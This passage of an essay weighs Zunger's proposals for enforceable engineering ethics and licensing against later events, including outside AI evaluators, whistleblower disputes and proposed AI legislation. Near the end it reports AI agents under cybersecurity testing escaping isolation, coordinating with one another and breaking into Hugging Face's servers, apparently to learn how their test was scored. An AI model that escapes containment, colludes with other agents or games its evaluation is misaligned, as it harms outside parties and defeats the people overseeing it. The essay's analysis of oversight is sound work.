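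The experiment had 168 participants, so it could have missed a small effect, and it measured only what people said they would do. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the comparison shows only what the code adds to a general reminder. In other fields, several experiments had found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, but others, including the study of business students on which this one was modelled, had found no effect. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that he still thought it admirable for the ACM to keep its code up to date.

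Vague wording may be part of the problem. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), which draws on a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites earlier research that found that such codes offer too little practical guidance. But the experiment tested a code with no penalty, which isn't what Zunger asked for. If anything, the result supports his view that rules need enforcement, although it can't show that enforcement would work.

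The study also gives tentative support to Zunger's account of physics, in which students learn responsibility from stories. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of them chose to write the cheating software. Those who didn't mention the case were significantly more willing to write it. The nineteen may have learned from the story, or students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway. The story also supports Zunger's point about refusal. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with their managers but didn't go to the authorities, and the cars went on sale.

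### The licence that hardly anyone wanted

When Zunger's essay appeared, the United States already had a licensing exam for software engineers, but it was about to be discontinued. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the country's engineering exams, introduced it in 2013. Several engineering bodies, including the Texas licensing board and the IEEE Computer Society, had helped develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it decided to drop this one after April 2019.

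Few people took the exam because most American software jobs require no licence, and passing mainly earned a candidate a title. The exam is therefore poor evidence about compulsory licensing, as in medicine and civil engineering. It does suggest that people in computing will not adopt licensing voluntarily.

The ACM had opposed licensing software engineers since around the turn of the century. Its council withdrew from a joint committee on software engineering because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. According to Communications of the ACM, the council called the effort "misguided" for assuming that software engineering would fit the existing system for professional engineers, and worried that licensing would distract from more practical measures. The ACM did set up a task force on safety-critical software under John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the investigator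 of the Therac-25 accidents, and the magazine reported that they would consider every option for protecting the public, "not simply licensing". *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* explains that the proposal was to license engineers who work on systems where errors can endanger people. It would probably not have covered an interface for sharing Facebook data. Zunger wants to cover far more of the industry than the proposal the ACM had already rejected.

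Fiesler objects that people can do harm with code without having a degree, and that a licensing system might not have covered many of the scandal's main figures. Besides Kogan, she names Wylie, who taught himself data science, and Zuckerberg, who left Harvard without finishing his degree.

This is a serious problem for a licence that attaches to people who call themselves computer scientists, but less so for one that attaches to the work. If computing certified its senior engineers, which is one of Zunger's models, it wouldn't matter what Kogan or Zuckerberg had studied. Facebook would have needed approval for the Graph API from a certified engineer whose career was at stake. That engineer would also have needed a standard to apply. A structural engineer can check a design against a building code, but in 2010 computing had no comparable standard for how much of a friend's data one user could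 give away.

A law-journal article excerpted in Security Boulevard's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) similarly proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products, so companies couldn't avoid the rule by changing their engineers' job titles. Licensed engineers would also develop technical standards for particular fields, which addresses the lack of a building code. However, the profession would police itself, and a national licence would still be hard to apply to developers abroad.

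### Green's objections

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, cites Zunger's and Fiesler's essays in the introduction to his critique of tech ethics. He lists both among sources for the view that harmful technology results from engineers' lack of ethical training and a shortage of ethical principles. This describes Fiesler's essay fairly well but leaves out Zunger's proposal that offenders face consequences.

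Green complains that tech ethics is vague and unenforceable. He cites a 2019 analysis that found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines agreeing on broad values such as fairness and transparency, and notes that companies' ethics boards lacked the authority to veto projects. His criticism applies to much of what the industry did in the years after Zunger's essay, but not to Zunger himself, since he asked for enforcement before most of those guidelines existed.

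Green also objects that tech ethics concentrates on individual engineers and their designs while ignoring business models and monopoly power. This is partly right about Zunger, whose penalties fall on the engineer who builds a product even when an executive ordered it and the company's income depends on it. But Green also observes that engineers who protest often resign or are replaced, and Zunger's penalties are meant to fix that weakness. Zunger also goes beyond improving what companies decide to build, since he thinks Facebook should never have released the Graph API. Green credits the most notable improvements in technology to collective action by activists, workers and journalists, and a rule that lets every engineer refuse at once would also be a form of collective action.

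Zunger has a weaker answer to the charge that companies absorb ethics into their own interests, because he wants industry and investors to have a say in the rules. Green describes how the European Commission convened an expert group of 52 people, only four of them ethicists, to write guidelines for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI applications should never cross, and industry representatives had them removed. If computing wrote its code of ethics in the same way, engineers could lose their careers only for breaking rules that employers had already accepted.

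## What the AI era shows about the argument

Zunger now works for one of the companies that his rules would have constrained. He is Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI and a corporate vice-president for AI safety and security. According to Microsoft's *Yonatan Zunger posts*, he worked at Humu and spent two years at Twitter before joining the company. Since 2024 he has explained in detail how to design for safety, but he has said much less about engineers whose employers don't want them to do so.

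### Safety from the first day

Zunger told NPR in April 2018, "Professionals think about how a system will fail" (transcript published by WFAE). He made the same point in The BlueHat Podcast's *Navigating AI Safety and Security Challenges with Yonatan Zunger* (2024). Product engineering, he said, is the study of how a system will work, and safety engineering is the study of how it will fail. He described civil engineers as "safety engineers who occasionally build bridges" and called treating product and safety engineering as separate "one of the great curses of modern computer science".

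In his Microsoft blog post *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger tells engineers to list what could go wrong and to have a plan for each item. A plan might mean redesigning the product, letting another part of the system (which includes its users) compensate, or being ready to notice the failure and respond. The team starts the list when someone has the idea for the product, keeps updating it until the product shuts down, and writes it all up as a safety plan that a reviewer can check. To fill the list, he said on the podcast, he goes through a design three times. He looks first at how each component might fail, then at people who might misuse the system, and then at people it might affect, some of whom will be more vulnerable than others.

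Starting early matters mainly because problems take less work to fix then. A small change to an early design can remove a whole class of failures, while finding the same problem two weeks before launch may set a project back six months. Zunger's slides for senior engineers, *Our Responsibility As Engineers* (2024), include a failure of his own from when he oversaw Google's social products as chief technology officer. When Google+ launched in 2011, every user's gender was public, because many languages need it to form a sentence such as "X shared a picture with you". Men immediately began searching the network for women to harass. A product manager had raised the problem a few weeks earlier, but the team had not prioritized fixing it.

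He also rejects the usual way of ranking risks, which multiplies likelihood by severity. That suits an insurer with a large portfolio, he argues, but not an engineer with one system. At Google's scale, rare events happen often. A colleague used to say that something that happens to one person in a million once a year happens there six times a day, which implies about 2.2 billion users. For truly rare disasters, the product is nearly meaningless. If a failure would cost $10 billion and its yearly probability is between one in ten million and one in ten thousand, the expected loss is between $1,000 and $1 million a year, which is little help in setting a budget. Zunger would instead assume that the failure will happen and ask what the plan is.

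Zunger adds that error is built into AI, so engineers should imagine replacing it with a room full of "well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires" and add the checks those people would need. He illustrates this with an imaginary tool that helps a bank's loan officers. An applicant who has worked without a break for five years on ten six-month contracts has five years of continuous employment, but her average job lasted six months. If the tool is designed to use the first number but receives the second, she looks like someone who can't keep a job. Zunger recommends defining data precisely wherever it passes between teams, testing the tool on a large set of cases, and having a second reviewer check a random sample of decisions. Experienced staff would handle disagreements and very large loans.

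VioGén, a Spanish system that uses a 35-question survey to estimate the danger to victims of domestic violence, suggests why the people using a system belong in the analysis. Police may overrule its rating, but they accept it more than 95% of the time. By Zunger's account, 247 people had died, and a closer study of 98 of those deaths found that the system had rated 56% of the cases as negligible or low risk. These figures can't show whether the police would have done better without it, and he says the system may be reducing deaths overall. But its designers relied on human judgement to catch mistakes, and an officer who disagreed with a low rating had to do extra work to justify the disagreement.

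This part of the essay has aged well, although the support for it comes from cases, not from comparing teams that did and didn't follow the method. Zunger has not changed it much for AI. The abstract of his 2025 keynote at the BlueHat IL conference, *What does AI safety and security mean?*, recommends "going back to the very basics of engineering technique".

### The missing half of the remedy

In the 2018 essay, Zunger also called for penalties, considered licences, and wanted the public to help decide the rules. None of this appears in the podcast, the slides, the blog post or the keynote abstract. He comes closest in the slides, where he asks what an engineer should do if senior people don't care about safety. He suggests finding allies higher up, tying safety to the product's success, or making executives see that they are personally exposed. He describes one "mean but effective trick",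 which is to tell an executive that the team is writing the emergency playbook and ask whether he or she will be the one making the legal or life-and-death decisions.

He then concedes that some leaders "literally don't care", and the next slide begins the summary. In 2018, his answer to this case was career-ending penalties.

I would be unfair to read the omission as a retraction.

Zunger now advises engineers who must work under today's rules, which is a different task from arguing for new ones, and it would be awkward for him, as a Microsoft executive, to demand licences for Microsoft's staff. Others have taken up the idea, including a writer in Lawfare who proposes mandatory, revocable licences for AI engineers. But Zunger's practical advice now depends on finding a manager who can be persuaded or embarrassed, and he wrote the essay partly because engineers don't always have such a manager.

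### Inspectors without a licence

AI companies have begun to let outsiders inspect their safety work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

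METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how much those redactions can matter. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where they relied on hidden evidence. Readers got more information than Facebook's users did in 2014, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

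The critic SE Gyges objected to the whole arrangement a month before it began, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The law would probably bar an accountant with such ties to a client from auditing it. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR could fix the first problem by choosing its staff differently, but only a law or a binding contract could fix the second. The comparison with accountants is relevant to Zunger's argument because accountants who sign dishonest audits can lose their licences, whereas AI evaluators can lose their reputations but have no licence to lose.

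### The power to refuse

Two weeks after the essay appeared, engineers at Google, Zunger's former employer, together tried to refuse a project. Google was helping the US military's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen later resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

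The employees won Google's pledge without a code of ethics or a licence, but it was only company policy, and Google removed it in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. Palantir had long since taken up work on Maven, which fits Zunger's warning about competitors who work around a standard. His remedy might not have helped, though. He accepted that physicists disagree about military research, and a code that needed broad agreement among engineers, companies and the public would hardly have banned it.

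Engineers can use such power to refuse to build something, but they may also need it to tell outsiders what they know. This was at issue in a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It gave no further details.

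The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

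The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A professional code wouldn't automatically settle it either, because the ACM's code also requires members to protect confidential information, with an exception for reporting violations to appropriate authorities. A profession could, however, have someone other than the employer decide whether the exception applied. OpenAI itself wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty.

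California law gives some protection in such disputes. SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to act. The list doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

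A separate provision of California's labour code protects workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Neither rule protects the engineers Zunger's penalties were mainly meant to help, those who refuse lawful work they consider harmful.

### When the engineer is a machine

Zunger's case for penalties assumes that an employer who loses one engineer must find another. Decrypt reported in October 2026 (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*) that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. A manager whose engineer refuses a task may be able to give it to an AI agent, which has no career to lose. The agent is like the unlicensed replacement in the worked example of the bonus and the licence, except that it doesn't need a bonus.

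Engineers still have some leverage, because about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a human to steer or contribute. A law could also require a certified engineer to approve a product regardless of who wrote it, much as a structural engineer can be responsible for drawings somebody else made. Automation weakens this version of Zunger's proposal the least, but an engineer who has to approve thousands of AI-written changes may come to accept them as readily as the Spanish police accepted VioGén's ratings.

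Companies are also trying to build judgement into AI systems. Zunger told The BlueHat Podcast in 2024 that most people who know how to weaponise anthrax would refuse to teach it, and that engineers need a way to capture that judgement. He recommended, among other techniques, having one AI review another's output while playing a responsible character, whose ethics come with the role.

In September 2026, Zunger's employer, Microsoft, published a draft code of conduct for its AI models and asked for comments (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Claims Journal summarized it as "People matter more than AI" (*Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have published comparable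 documents for their models.

A model that follows such a code could be better at refusing than a person, since it doesn't need a salary and every copy has the same training. But the company that trains the model also writes the code and can rewrite it, as Google rewrote its principles. Zunger wanted rules that would help an engineer resist an employer, but a model's code of conduct offers the public much less protection from the company that owns the model than from the people who use it.

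### Was July 2026 a reckoning?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

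The case partly supports Zunger's method, since he tells engineers to ask questions like "What happens if the isolation fails?" about each component. But the case also weakens his comparison of AI with inexperienced new hires. A bank that plans for well-meaning beginners will prepare for mistakes, but probably not for more than half of them to join a break-in at another company. When engineers follow his advice to look for people who might misuse a system, they would also have to consider the system itself as a possible culprit.

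The incident also doesn't fit his warning about inaction very neatly. OpenAI employed safety researchers, and the break-in happened during an evaluation of what its models could do. California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, nevertheless alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The court will have to consider something close to Zunger's question of how a system might fail, but the defendant is a company, as in the Therac-25 lawsuits.

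Congress has not yet passed a law in response. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, similar to the power Frances Kelsey used to keep thalidomide off the American market. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

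By Zunger's standard, the events of July 2026 look more like a near miss than a reckoning. The agents did real damage to another company's security, but nothing on the scale of Hiroshima or the St Francis Dam. A reckoning in his sense also changes how newcomers learn the work, and a few months is too short to see that in universities. So far the companies have responded by admitting inspectors, and California has gone to court. Professional bodies have had no comparable role, which is closer to what Vardi expected in 2019 than to what Zunger proposed.

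The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a company could no longer end the inspections at will. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
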